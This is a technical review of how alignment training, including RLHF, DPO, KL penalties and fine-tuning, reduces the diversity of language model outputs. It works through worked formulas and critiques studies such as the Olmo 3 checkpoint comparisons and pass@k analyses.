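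People's reasons for writing could also affect the result. Hobbyists who post stories online may try to avoid clichés, while someone paid per task may submit the first idea that comes to mind. A fair test would give people and models the same instructions, including any request to be original. Deng and colleagues criticize earlier studies for giving models helpful prompts that the human participants didn't get. They gave both groups a procedure for revising their ideas to be more different, which increased the models' diversity but not the people's.

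Human answers also vary more in wording than models' answers, so embeddings of raw text tend to exaggerate the gap in diversity between models and people. Comparing labels for the underlying ideas, or plot summaries like those Azad and Baten used, reduces this problem. It also helps to compare equal numbers of answers from models and people.

Crowd workers may also use chatbots to write their answers, which can make a model's diversity look much closer to people's than it is. Suppose people spread their answers evenly over ten ideas and a chatbot always gives one of the ten. If a fifth of the supposedly human answers came from the chatbot, the effective number of ideas based on the Simpson index would fall from 10 to 7.4. If half did, it would fall to 3.1.

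Human answers collected as a baseline may have been written by language models. Schaeffer and colleagues collected human answers to three prompts in a small pilot study, but suspected that language models had written most of them and didn't use them as a baseline. Deng and colleagues recruited 121 people and excluded those who spent more than 10% of the session away from the survey page, which left 99. That check can miss someone who uses a chatbot on a phone, and it can exclude someone who left the page only to answer a message.

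Removing answers because they sound like a chatbot's would be worse. A person who writes that time is a river might be removed for giving a common human answer, and the remaining answers would be more varied than what people actually write. Checks on how participants behave avoid this bias because they don't depend on what anyone wrote.

Older answers are another option. The stories in Azad and Baten's baseline come from WritingPrompts, a collection published in 2018, before chatbots could have written them. But because they are old, a model may have seen them during training. Old collections also cover only the questions people asked at the time, so an evaluator who wants human answers to the requests in Infinity-Chat would still have to collect new ones.

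## Why alignment training can narrow a model's answers

Alignment training usually rewards responses one at a time, and an average of such rewards carries no information about how the responses differ. Like the two planet models at the start, a model that always returns one good horse name and a model that spreads evenly over ten equally good ones get the same average. In general, a model that gives response $y$ with probability $p(y)$ has the expected reward

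$$E[r] = \sum_y p(y)\, r(y)$$

Moving probability from one answer to another with the same reward leaves this sum unchanged. The same is true of accuracy, average helpfulness ratings and any other average of single-response scores. Using more prompts or samples makes these averages more precise but still can't reveal a loss of variety. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) cites a deployed system whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluation periods while its output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5. The example is second-hand, but it is what one would expect if nobody scores the responses as a set.

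Even when rewards differ only slightly, a model maximizes expected reward by putting all the probability on the highest-scoring answer. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two answers, where 51% of raters prefer the first. An accurate reward model scores the first answer slightly higher, and a model that maximizes expected reward then gives that answer every time, even though 49% of raters preferred the other.

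### The optimum with a KL penalty

Developers often add a penalty for moving away from the *reference model*, which is the model as it was before RL. The penalty keeps the text coherent and makes it harder to exploit errors in the reward model. It is usually the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the reference probabilities $p_{\text{ref}}$, multiplied by a strength $b$, so training maximizes

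$$\sum_y p(y)\, r(y) - b \sum_y p(y) \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)}$$

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) includes a short derivation of the optimum. Since the probabilities must add up to 1, the derivative for each response has to equal a constant, the same for all responses. This gives $r(y) - b \ln \frac{p(y)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y)} = \text{constant}$, and therefore

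$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)\, e^{r(y)/b}$$

For two answers, the constant cancels out:

$$\frac{p(y_1)}{p(y_2)} = \frac{p_{\text{ref}}(y_1)}{p_{\text{ref}}(y_2)} \times e^{(r(y_1)-r(y_2))/b}$$

For example, a reference model might give two acceptable answers 60% and 40% of the time. If the first answer's reward is 0.2 higher and $b = 0.1$, the ratio of their probabilities grows by a factor of $e^2$, from 1.5 to 11.1, which raises the first answer's share to 91.7%. The effective numbers in the table come from the Simpson index.

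| Reward gap | $b$ | First answer | Second answer | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Any | 60% | 40% | 1.92 |
| 0.2 for the first | 0.1 | 91.7% | 8.3% | 1.18 |
| 0.2 for the first | 0.05 | 98.8% | 1.2% | 1.02 |
| 0.2 for the second | 0.1 | 16.9% | 83.1% | 1.39 |
| 0.2 for the second | 0.493 | 50% | 50% | 2.00 |

If the two rewards are 1.0 and 0.8, the average reward rises from 0.92 in the first row to 0.98 in the second, which looks like an improvement. RL can also make answers more even, as in the last row, but only if the reward favours the rarer answer by about the right amount for the chosen $b$.

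A reward gap of 0.2 reflects only a slight preference among raters. Reward models usually learn from pairs of responses under the Bradley-Terry model, in which the share of raters who prefer the first response is $1/(1+e^{-(r_1-r_2)})$. With a gap of 0.2, 55% of raters prefer the higher-reward answer. A model with distributional pluralism would match the raters' split and give the two answers 55% and 45% of the time, whereas the optimum at $b = 0.1$ gives them 91.7% and 8.3% of the time.

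Exactly equal rewards are probably rare when people supply the preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024), annotators consistently preferred one response in 45.5% of the pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Some of these preferences may reflect real differences that a five-point scale is too coarse to record, but training on them can lead a reward model to give different scores to answers that are about equally good.

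GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use the ratio formula to argue that maximizing the objective often produces collapse, even with unlimited computing power and perfect optimization. If two answers start out equally likely and their rewards differ by 0.1, then at $b = 0.001$, which they call a common setting, the better answer becomes $e^{100}$, or about $2.7 \times 10^{43}$, times as likely as the other.

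*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) draws nearly the opposite conclusion from the same optimum, that the KL penalty prevents mode collapse, because the optimum gives every answer a nonzero probability if the reference model does. The mathematics is right, but a nonzero probability can be as small as $10^{-43}$, and a user would never see an answer that unlikely. The result therefore doesn't rule out mode collapse in the sense of concentration on a few answers.

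When two answers earn equal rewards, the optimum keeps them in the same ratio as the reference model at any value of $b$, so weakening the penalty never helps the rarer answer catch up with the more common one. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 45% of the time, another 3% of the time and wrong answers otherwise. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, a weak penalty leads to shares of about 94% and 6% for the two solutions. The first solution was already 15 times as common as the second, and the second is now twice as likely as before. It is therefore more accurate to say that RL has preserved an existing imbalance than to count this as a collapsed optimum, as GX-Chen and colleagues do.

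### Does the direction of the KL penalty matter?

The penalty above is the *reverse* KL divergence, which averages over the new model's responses. The *forward* divergence averages over the reference model's responses, so it heavily penalizes a model for dropping an answer that the reference model gives. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the usual view that reverse KL tends to concentrate a model on one peak of a distribution, while forward KL tends to make it cover them all. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity in models trained to reason with RL to this property of reverse KL.

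GX-Chen and colleagues reply that the usual view applies to models too simple to fit the target, such as a single bell curve fitted to two peaks. A language model is flexible enough to fit both peaks, so a narrow result suggests that the target itself is narrow. They also derive the optimum with a forward penalty, $b\,p_{\text{ref}}(y)/(\Lambda - r(y))$, where the constant $\Lambda$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. In the 60/40 example with a reward gap of 0.2, the first answer's probability is 85.2% at $b = 0.1$ and 91.4% at $b = 0.05$. At these settings, the forward penalty still narrows the answers, though less than the reverse penalty does. With equal rewards, both penalties leave the ratio at 60/40.

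If the target causes the narrowing, a trained model's proportions should match those the formula gives for its rewards and reference model. If they are narrower than that, the cause is how training approaches the target.

GX-Chen and colleagues' own remedy adjusts the reward to change the target. Every answer above a quality threshold gets the reward of one common good answer, plus a bonus for being rarer than that answer. In the 60/40 example at $b = 0.1$, the second answer would get the first one's reward plus $0.1 \ln 1.5$, or about 0.04, and the optimum would be an even split. But the split is even across individual responses, so a distinct answer with many possible wordings would still get a larger share than one with few.

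### Preference collapse

Xiao and colleagues use the same optimum to explain how a trained model can fail to reflect raters' preferences even if the reward model represents those preferences perfectly. At $b = 1$, the optimum multiplies the reference model's shares by the raters' shares and rescales the results. If the reference model is evenly split, the trained model's shares match the raters' shares. But if the reference model gives one answer 99% of the time and the other 1%, and 70% of raters prefer the rarer answer, the products are $0.99 \times 0.3 = 0.297$ and $0.01 \times 0.7 = 0.007$, so the trained model still gives the first answer 97.7% of the time. Xiao and colleagues call the extreme form of this *preference collapse*. They show that replacing the KL divergence with others in the same general family doesn't remove the bias, because the reference model's shares remain in the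 formula.

Their alternative replaces the penalty with a reward for entropy, which makes the optimal probability of a response $y$ proportional to $e^{r(y)}$, so a 55/45 preference produces a 55/45 split. Because this would give some probability to every meaningless string, they keep the ordinary penalty for text that is very unlikely under the reference model. They tested both methods on Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B by measuring the KL divergence between each trained model's relative probabilities for two responses and the reward model's preference. At $b = 1$, their method lowered the divergence from 2.23 to 1.57 for Llama and from 1.16 to 0.68 for OPT.

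This improvement isn't clear evidence of more varied answers. At $b = 0.1$, Llama's entropy was slightly lower with the new method (0.82 to 0.90, depending on a threshold) than with the standard one (0.92), while its responses were longer (207 to 256 tokens, compared with 131). The test also compares the probabilities of exact texts. If two responses average a probability of $1/e$ per token and one is 20 tokens longer, the shorter is $e^{20}$ (about 485 million) times as likely. Xiao and colleagues suspect that length explains why the reference model's preferences between two responses were so often close to 0% or 100%. A strong preference for a sentence recommending coffee over a longer one recommending tea doesn't show how often the model recommends tea across all wordings.

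### A bias toward familiar text

The reward itself may favour the answers that a model already gives most often. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, propose that human raters prefer familiar, predictable text even when it is no better, and that this *typicality bias* is a major cause of mode collapse. They point to psychological findings that people like things more after repeated exposure and tend to judge easily processed statements as truer. (The paper's title refers to a prompting method that it offers as a remedy.)

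They model the reward as true quality plus a bonus for text that a base model finds likely:

$$r(y) = r_{\text{true}}(y) + \alpha \ln p_{\text{ref}}(y)$$

A noise term that is the same for all responses to a prompt cancels out. Substituting this reward into the KL-regularized optimum gives

$$p(y) \propto p_{\text{ref}}(y)^{1+\alpha/b}\, e^{r_{\text{true}}(y)/b}$$

If $\alpha$ is positive, the exponent is above 1 and sharpens the reference distribution, much as a low temperature does. Among answers of equal true quality, the model then favors the more familiar ones.

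To estimate $\alpha$, the researchers used HelpSteer, a dataset in which people rated responses for correctness and overall helpfulness. They formed 6,874 pairs of responses that answered the same prompt and had equal correctness ratings, then tested whether the more predictable response was rated more helpful. The estimate was 0.57 using one base model's probabilities and 0.65 using another's. A response was 17 to 19 percentage points more likely to be rated the more helpful of the pair when its relative predictability was one standard deviation above average than when it was one below.

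Suppose two single-token answers are equal in true quality and start with a 60/40 split. With $\alpha = 0.57$ and $b = 0.1$, the exponent is 6.7. The ratio of their shares rises from 1.5 to $1.5^{6.7}$, or about 15, so the first answer's share rises to 93.8%. Without the bias, it would have stayed at 60%.

The effect could be much smaller for longer responses. The estimates of $\alpha$ use the average log-probability per token, but the formula uses the log-probability of the whole response. For two responses of 100 tokens each, the whole-response coefficient would be a hundredth as large. The exponent would be 1.057, and a 60/40 split would become only 60.6/39.4. The regression supports the claim that a bias exists, but not that it plays a central role in making stories and essays less varied.

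Equally correct responses can also differ in quality. A clear, well-organized response may be both more predictable and more useful than a muddled one with the same facts, so part of the estimated bias may be a reasonable preference. This problem is worse in a second test, which didn't control for quality at all. Across four preference datasets, five base models gave the preferred response a higher probability in 51.6% to 61.7% of pairs. In one of the datasets, GPT-4 supplied the preferences instead of people.

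A preference for common language also appears in reward models. *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) tested how ten reward models score single words. For a prompt about the "best" thing, all ten tended to score more frequent words higher, and seven did so for a prompt about the "worst" thing. The effect remained after controlling for how positive or negative the words are. The paper suggests that it may come from the pretrained language models underlying the reward models. If so, collecting less biased human ratings would only partly solve the problem.

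Language models that replace human raters may have a similar bias. In *Who Judges Matters* (2026), model judges favoured responses from their own model family, and accounting for how predictable each response was to the judge reduced this effect by 61%. The study doesn't establish that predictability caused the preference. Training also doesn't necessarily strengthen the bias. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's writing more predictable but hardly changes how strongly the model favours predictable writing as a judge.

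### Other proposed causes

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) can make a model as narrow as its teachers, the models that wrote its training examples. If one teacher compares time to a river in 90% of its responses, another does so in 80%, and each supplies half the examples, a student that learns their proportions perfectly will make the comparison 85% of the time. Karouzos and colleagues suspect that this kind of narrowing affected the reasoning version of Olmo 3, whose two teachers were QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. The version that answers directly was trained on broader data, partly from several GPT models, and kept more variety after SFT. However, its SFT started from the fine-tuned reasoning model, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of teachers. SFT can also make a model's answers more varied. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) reports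 too little or too much diversity, depending on the model and dataset, and finds that fine-tuning can bring diversity closer to the target in either case.

**DPO can push down rejected answers.** The DPO loss depends on how much the preferred response's probability has grown relative to the rejected one's, so a model can reduce the loss while both become less likely. Suppose both start at 10%, and training takes the preferred one to 8% and the rejected one to 1%. The ratio of preferred to rejected has risen from 1 to 8, and the 11 percentage points they lost have gone to responses that nobody compared. At that point, the loss is eight times as sensitive to a change in the rejected response's probability as to the same change in the preferred one's. Karouzos and colleagues cite separate studies of this imbalance and of the shift toward unintended responses. Pushing down the rejected response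 harms variety most when that response was itself acceptable, as when a rater had to choose between two good names for a horse.

**Verifiable rewards can favour one method.** Olmo 3's RL stage had no KL penalty, so the KL formula's prediction that the ratio between two equally rewarded solutions stays the same does not apply. Without the penalty, every mix of correct solutions has the same expected reward, and the mix a model ends up with depends on the path of training. In the simplest form of RL, each answer has its own score, which changes in proportion to the answer's probability times the difference between its reward and the average. Suppose a model gives one correct solution 60% of the time, another 20% and a wrong answer 20%. If correct answers earn 1 and wrong ones 0, the average reward is 0.8. The scores of the correct solutions then rise in proportion to $0.6 \times 0.2 = 0.12$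 and $0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.04$, so the first becomes even more likely relative to the second. Karouzos and colleagues offer a similar explanation for the loss of variety on school maths problems, where one method already dominates.

A KL penalty may not prevent this narrowing if one method succeeds more often. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) applies the KL formula to whole solution strategies instead of single responses. Suppose a model uses two methods 60% and 40% of the time, and they succeed in 90% and 70% of attempts. If training can change which method the model chooses but not how well it carries them out, the difference of 0.2 in success acts like the reward gap in the table above, and the first method's optimal share rises to 91.7% at $b = 0.1$. If training can also remove the errors within each method, that share rises only to about 66%. The amount of narrowing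 therefore depends on what the model can learn as well as on the reward.

A chat template is the fixed format in which an assistant receives conversations, with special markers for where each turn begins and ends. Since post-training examples use this format, a model may learn to give its standard answers whenever the markers appear. Both *Verbalized Sampling* and Karouzos and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Yun and colleagues that links chat templates to lower diversity. To test this explanation, an evaluator can send the same request to the same model with and without the template. If the answers are more varied without it, the template is at least partly responsible.

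These arguments don't establish which cause dominates in a particular model. The formulas describe a perfectly optimized result, but developers stop training early and rarely publish the reward gaps. Different causes can also produce the same outcome. At $b = 0.1$, a rise from 60% to 91.7% could come from a true quality gap of 0.2, a typicality bias of $\alpha = 0.49$ between equally good answers, or SFT examples in which 91.7% of responses give the first answer. To tell these causes apart, researchers need to measure the same model before and after each stage of training, preferably changing the data while keeping the method the same.

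## Measuring diversity before and after alignment training

Developers of open models often release a *checkpoint*, a saved version of the model, after each stage of training. To find out how a stage changed the variety of responses, researchers can send the same prompts to the base model and every checkpoint, draw the same number of responses with the same sampling settings, and compare the sample sets. They also need to measure quality at each checkpoint, because a base model can give varied answers by being wrong in many different ways.

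Keeping everything except the training constant is hard because developers recommend different sampling settings for different checkpoints, and those settings affect diversity by themselves. Karouzos and colleagues, who compared 13 versions of Olmo 3, sampled all of them at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. They also sampled the base model at its recommended settings, temperature 1 and top-p 0.7, which raised the average embedding distance between its responses from 0.323 to 0.368. If they had used each model's recommended settings, they would have counted that difference as an effect of training.

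The prompt format is a harder problem. A base model continues text, so it may answer a request for a story with more requests. To compare stories, Springer and colleagues had base models continue the opening "Once upon a time" but asked post-trained models for a story that begins that way, so the two kinds of model received different prompts. The test with and without a chat template, described earlier, would help here too.

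Response length distorts measures that count words, because long texts repeat more of their n-grams than short ones do. Karouzos and colleagues use a corrected score. It divides the number of different n-grams, $U$, by the number to expect if all $T$ n-grams were random draws from a vocabulary of size $V$:

$$\frac{U}{V\left[1-\left(\frac{V-1}{V}\right)^T\right]}$$

The denominator comes from the formula that gave 5.9 different planets for ten random draws from eight, so a model that named three planets in ten tries would score 3/5.9, or 0.51. Embedding measures seem less sensitive to length. Across the Olmo models, answers to GSM8K's school maths problems averaged 137 words, with an average embedding distance of 0.128. Answers to TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, averaged 142 words, with an average distance of 0.262. The kind of task evidently matters more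 than length, although length could still have an effect within a task.

### Early comparisons

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*, studied the stages of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which is RL with a reward model trained on people's preferences. They compared models after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), models after RLHF, and best-of-N sampling, in which a reward model picks the best of N responses. Best-of-N is a useful comparison because it applies a reward model without changing the language model's weights. For each condition, they measured the variety of the output and how well the model handled inputs unlike its training data. *Curiosity-Driven Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) reports that they found models trained with RLHF less diverse than those trained only with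 SFT.

That comparison starts from the SFT model, so it can't show how much variety SFT had already removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* follows a series of models through each step of a controlled fine-tuning setup. It separates the spread of a model's next-token probabilities from the variety of its finished responses, and reports that SFT and reward-based training affect the two differently. A flatter next-token distribution may only mean the model has more ways to word the same answer.

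Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2025), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, compared aligned and non-aligned models with each other and with people. In one of their tasks, a participant picks the colour they most associate with a word such as "chalk" or "obligation", then does so again later. Suppose two different people's choices are no further apart than one person's two choices. The colours may be widely scattered, but everyone could still share the same vague idea of the word. The researchers therefore score the gap between the two distances:

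$$d = \frac{|\Delta E_{\text{internal}} - \Delta E_{\text{population}}|}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $\Delta E$ is the perceptual difference between two colours chosen either by the same person or by different people. If both differences are 40, the score is 0, even though the choices vary widely. If one person's choices are 20 apart and different people's are 40 apart, the score is 14.1. Human participants averaged 15.82 over 199 words.

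Each model simulated 150 participants. The researchers varied the simulated participants by raising the temperature or giving each one a persona with a home town, age and occupation. In another task, participants judged which of two animals, or which of two American politicians, was more similar to a third. A statistical model estimated the probability that a population holds more than one concept of each word. For people, this probability was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. No language model was as diverse as people, and the aligned versions were generally less diverse than their non-aligned counterparts.

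The five pairs don't all isolate alignment. In four, the non-aligned model had already been instruction-tuned, but the fifth compares the Llama 2 base model with its chat version, so the difference includes the effect of supervised fine-tuning (SFT). Mistral-Instruct and Zephyr share a base model, but different developers trained them on different examples. Tulu 2 and its DPO version isolate alignment better. The study is therefore good evidence that aligned assistants of that generation gave less varied answers than comparable models, but weaker evidence about which training step caused this.

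### Thirteen versions of Olmo 3

Karouzos and colleagues examined the training steps separately, using 13 models with seven billion parameters each. One is the base model. Three are checkpoints of the Think line, which reasons at length before answering, and three are checkpoints of the Instruct line, which answers directly. Both lines went through SFT, DPO and RL in that order. The other six models, called RL-Zero, went straight from the base model to RL, with rewards for mathematics, code, following instructions or a mixture.

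Each model answered every prompt 16 times across 15 tasks, which ranged from summaries and stories to mathematics and programming. Most tasks had 500 prompts. The researchers removed the reasoning text before comparing answers, then measured semantic diversity as the average cosine distance between the answers' embeddings. The table gives the share of the base model's semantic diversity that remained after each stage, averaged over the tasks.

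| Line | After SFT | After DPO | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Think | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Instruct | 62% | 39% | 34% |
| RL-Zero | No SFT | No DPO | 93% |

SFT removed 62% of the base model's semantic diversity in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line. DPO removed a further 4 percentage points from Think and 23 from Instruct. Think had less diversity left to lose, but DPO also removed a smaller share of what remained, about a tenth compared with over a third for Instruct. The two lines finished close together, so comparing only the final models could suggest that training had affected both in the same way.

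The 38% loss in the Instruct line is relative to the base model, but Instruct's SFT started from the fine-tuned Think model, which had only 38% of the base model's diversity left. SFT raised that to 62%. Most of the increase came from a few kinds of task. On XSum, which asks for one-sentence summaries of news stories, the average distance rose from 0.090 to 0.282, while on WildBench, a set of real user requests, it fell from 0.160 to 0.129.

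RL-Zero's 93% is weak evidence for skipping SFT and DPO, because these models had also changed much less in other ways, and a model that still writes like its base model will keep most of the base model's variety. On GSM8K, they were right on the first attempt 50% to 61% of the time, about as often as the base model. On WritingPrompts, a collection of story requests, GPT-4.1 mini judged their stories about equal to the base model's.

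Karouzos and colleagues suggest that the type of reward predicts how much diversity a model loses, since the RL-Zero model rewarded for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's diversity and the one rewarded for code kept 88%. A later version trained on code doesn't fit this explanation well. It solved 66.5% of HumanEval's programming problems on the first attempt, compared with 2.7% for the earlier one, but it gave more varied answers on all eight tasks that involve summaries, instructions, stories or open questions.

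### The answer depends on the measure

The researchers used four measures, which gave different estimates of how much variety disappeared. The table shows averages of the per-task scores. The entailment score excludes the three programming tasks.

| Measure | Base model | Instruct, final | Think, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average embedding distance | 0.32 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| Vendi Score | 3.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 |
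| Entailment-based diversity | 1.03 | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Different n-grams, corrected for length | 0.42 | 0.58 | 0.58 |

The Vendi Score fell from about 3.4 effective answers to fewer than 2 in a sample of 16. Because the score uses the same embeddings as the average distance, the agreement between the two measures isn't independent confirmation. But variety in wording rose. The final Think model had more varied n-grams than the base model on ten of the 15 tasks.

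The two measures diverge most on stories. On WritingPrompts, the n-gram score rose from 0.23 for the base model to 0.80 for the final Think model, while the Vendi Score fell from 6.9 to 2.6. One possible reason is that the n-gram score also counts repetition within a response, so a base model that keeps repeating a sentence scores poorly even if its 16 stories have nothing in common. Measuring only wording would suggest that post-training made the stories much more varied.

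The entailment measure starts at 1, adds the probability that two responses contradict each other, and subtracts the probability that one implies the other. Two responses about different things, such as stories with different plots or summaries of different articles, therefore score about 1, so the measure captures little of how different they are. The small fall from 1.03 is weak evidence against a large loss of variety, although it shows that the embedding result doesn't hold equally for every definition of meaning.

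The losses also differed by task. Both final models kept 22% of the base model's semantic diversity on prompts from PRISM, a dataset about values and contested topics, and 37% on stories. On geometry problems, Think kept 62% and Instruct 51%. A narrower range may be an improvement in geometry if the missing answers were mistakes, but it is a loss on contested topics if reasonable views have disappeared. Karouzos and colleagues note that their scores can't show whether this happened, because embedding distances don't identify which perspectives are missing.

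Memorized test material probably does not explain the losses on stories and values. The researchers searched the post-training data for 13-word sequences that also occur in the test prompts and found almost none for WritingPrompts and PRISM. For HumanEval, 15% to 30% of the text overlapped, depending on the stage and line.

### Lost errors and lost correct answers

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become more alike even if it still uses every correct method it used before. Suppose a base model solves a problem by each of two methods 20% of the time and gives six different wrong answers 10% of the time each. Two of its responses differ with probability 0.86. After training, it uses each method half the time and makes no mistakes, so two responses differ with probability 0.50. Among correct responses alone, the probability is 0.50 both before and after training, so the whole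 drop comes from eliminating wrong answers.

Karouzos and colleagues applied this idea to tasks that a program can check. For prompts with at least two correct responses, they compared the embedding distance among all responses with the distance among correct ones. Any part of the drop in diversity that persists among correct responses can't be due to the removal of errors.

Their clearest case is IFEval, which tests whether a model follows checkable instructions such as a word limit. The average distance among all responses fell from 0.349 for the base model to 0.154 for the final Instruct model, a drop of 0.195. Among correct responses it fell from 0.333 to 0.155, a drop of 0.178. Dividing one by the other gives

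$$\frac{0.178}{0.195} = 91\%$$

The same calculation for the final Think model gives 95%. The paper reports 83.4%, so it presumably averages over prompts or models differently. By any of these figures, most of the drop on IFEval remains among responses that followed the instructions. The table repeats the calculation for the final Instruct model on all six tasks.

| Task | Distance, all responses | Distance, correct responses | Drop that persists | Paper's figure |
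|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | 0.349 to 0.154 | 0.333 to 0.155 | 91% | 83.4% |
| Algebra | 0.146 to 0.057 | 0.119 to 0.057 | 70% | 57–64% |
| GSM8K | 0.172 to 0.078 | 0.135 to 0.074 | 65% | 57–64% |
| Geometry | 0.198 to 0.101 | 0.145 to 0.087 | 60% | 57–64% |
| MBPP (programming) | 0.291 to 0.069 | 0.196 to 0.058 | 62% | 38% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 0.411 to 0.093 | 0.123 to 0.091 | 10% | Under 10% |

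The figures for MBPP disagree by too much for a difference in averaging to be a likely explanation. The printed distances imply that 62% of the drop persists among correct programs and the other 38% comes from having fewer incorrect ones. The paper gives 38% as the share that persists, so it may have swapped the two. If so, MBPP is more like mathematics than like HumanEval, and the paper's conclusion that programming shows less real narrowing depends mainly on HumanEval.

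HumanEval is a poor basis for this comparison. The base model solved only 23 of the 164 problems (14%) in 16 attempts, so its distance among correct programs comes from at most 23 problems, probably the easiest, while the post-trained models' figures cover nearly all 164. A fair comparison would have to use only problems that both models solved at least twice. That restriction could raise or lower the 10% figure.

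Comparing the structure of programs gives similar results. The researchers split each correct program into the branches of its syntax tree and measured how few branches each pair of programs shared. On MBPP, the average difference fell from 0.927 for the base model to 0.590 for Think and 0.693 for Instruct. On HumanEval, it fell from 0.590 to 0.531 for Think and was unchanged for Instruct. The paper's main text compares Think's score on HumanEval (0.531) with the base model's score on MBPP (0.927), which makes the gap look larger than it is on either task.

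On IFEval, a rambling text that meets its word limit counts as correct, so some of the variety lost among correct responses may have been variety in rambling. Stories and opinions have no correctness check. GPT-4.1 mini preferred the final Think and Instruct models' stories to the base model's about 97% of the time, so much of the base model's variety probably consisted of weak stories. The scores don't measure how much of that variety a reader would miss.

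Variety among attempts is useful when a program takes the most common of several answers. On GSM8K, this majority vote over 16 attempts raised the base model's accuracy from 56% to 80%, but raised the Think model's by only 0.4 points. Think was already right 93% of the time, so it had little room to improve. Algebra allows a fairer comparison because the RL-Zero model trained on mathematics and Think with its reasoning switched off were each right about 49% of the time before voting. Voting added 15 points for RL-Zero and 7 for Think.

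Karouzos and colleagues attribute RL-Zero's larger gain to its more varied correct solutions. But voting counts only final answers, so reaching the correct answer by different methods doesn't add votes. Voting helps when the wrong answers are scattered enough that none of them outnumbers the right one. On TruthfulQA, where most of the votes can go to the same misconception, voting made every model slightly less accurate.

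### Switching off the reasoning

Reasoning towards one conclusion might itself make the Think models' answers more alike. Karouzos and colleagues tested this by making the same models answer without the reasoning text. Accuracy fell (from 87.7% to 55.6% on HumanEval for the final model), but they report that the diversity of the answers didn't change. They conclude that training had built the loss of diversity into the model's weights.

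The scores for individual tasks support this, except on the three summary tasks. On the other 12 tasks, the final model's average embedding distance is 0.118 with or without the reasoning. On the summary tasks, it roughly doubles without the reasoning. For summaries of Reddit posts, it rises from 0.161 to 0.323, close to the base model's 0.353.

The summaries also got much worse. Against reference summaries, the final model's win rate fell from 38% to 12.5% on Reddit posts and from 98% to 50% on longer news articles, so some of the recovered variety probably comes from bad summaries. Still, the general claim that switching off the reasoning leaves diversity unchanged is too strong. The experiment also tested only one change at inference time, so it doesn't rule out that prompts or sampling methods could restore more variety.

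### Larger models and the growing gap

All 13 Olmo models are the same size, whereas Springer and colleagues compared base and post-trained models from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, using four sizes of Qwen 2.5 and four of Llama 3. A language model gave each story single-word labels for eight attributes, including the main character's name, the location and the genre. The diversity score is the entropy of the labels, averaged over the attributes, so stories set in many places score higher than stories all set in the same village.

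The gap in diversity between the base and post-trained models widened with model size because the base models became more varied and the post-trained models became less varied.

The gap also remained when the researchers prompted models for more variety. They had models either brainstorm ideas before writing or write several stories in one conversation with an instruction to make them different. Both methods raised the entropy, the second more than the first, but neither reached the base models' level. Larger post-trained models were still less varied than smaller ones, except that size made little difference for Llama when it wrote several stories in one conversation.

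Springer and colleagues think that larger models lose more variety because they fit the fine-tuning data, including its narrowness, more closely. In their own training runs, models that assigned higher probability to unseen fine-tuning examples wrote less varied stories. Training on more examples reduced variety further.

This mechanism is plausible, and the runs with different amounts of data are stronger evidence than a comparison of published models. Developers don't always train small and large versions the same way, so published models may differ in more than size. The entropy score also counts a base model's off-topic or incoherent stories. Larger base models presumably write fewer of these, so such stories are a less likely explanation for the rising line for base models.

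### When base models overtake

Evidence on reasoning tasks comes from a different measure, pass@k. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared base models with versions trained by RL on rewards that a program can check. The trained models did better with one or a few attempts per problem. With 256 or more attempts, the base models caught up or overtook them, according to the summary *Does RL Incentivize Reasoning in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* Yue and colleagues concluded that RL helps a model find solutions more reliably but doesn't extend the range of problems it can solve.

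The pass@k curves of a base model and a trained model can cross if training makes the model reliable on most problems but unable to solve the rest. Suppose the base model solves every problem with probability 0.05 per attempt, while the trained model always solves 60% of the problems and never solves the others. The trained model's pass@k is then 60% for every $k$, while the base model's is $1-0.95^k$, which starts at 5% and first exceeds 60% at $k=18$.

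| Attempts | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

In this example, the trained model can no longer solve two problems in five, although its accuracy on one attempt is 12 times the base model's. Most users would still prefer the trained model, but someone who can check answers automatically and make 64 attempts would prefer the base model.

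The crossing is hard to interpret when wrong reasoning can lead to the right answer. If the answer to a problem is a whole number from 0 to 999, random guessing finds it within 256 attempts about 23% of the time. A base model whose guesses vary widely could therefore overtake a trained model without validly solving more problems. Checking the reasoning as well as the answers would show how much of the lead is due to luck. Programs that must pass many tests are harder to guess, so a crossing on programming problems is better evidence than one on problems with short numerical answers.

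NeurIPS named Yue and colleagues' paper a runner-up for best paper in 2025, and researchers have since tried to explain why this kind of training reduces diversity. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026), for instance, treats the loss as a result of training for too long. The curves describe particular models after a particular amount of training, and longer training or different problems could give another result, so they don't establish the broader conclusion that RL can't teach a model to solve new problems.

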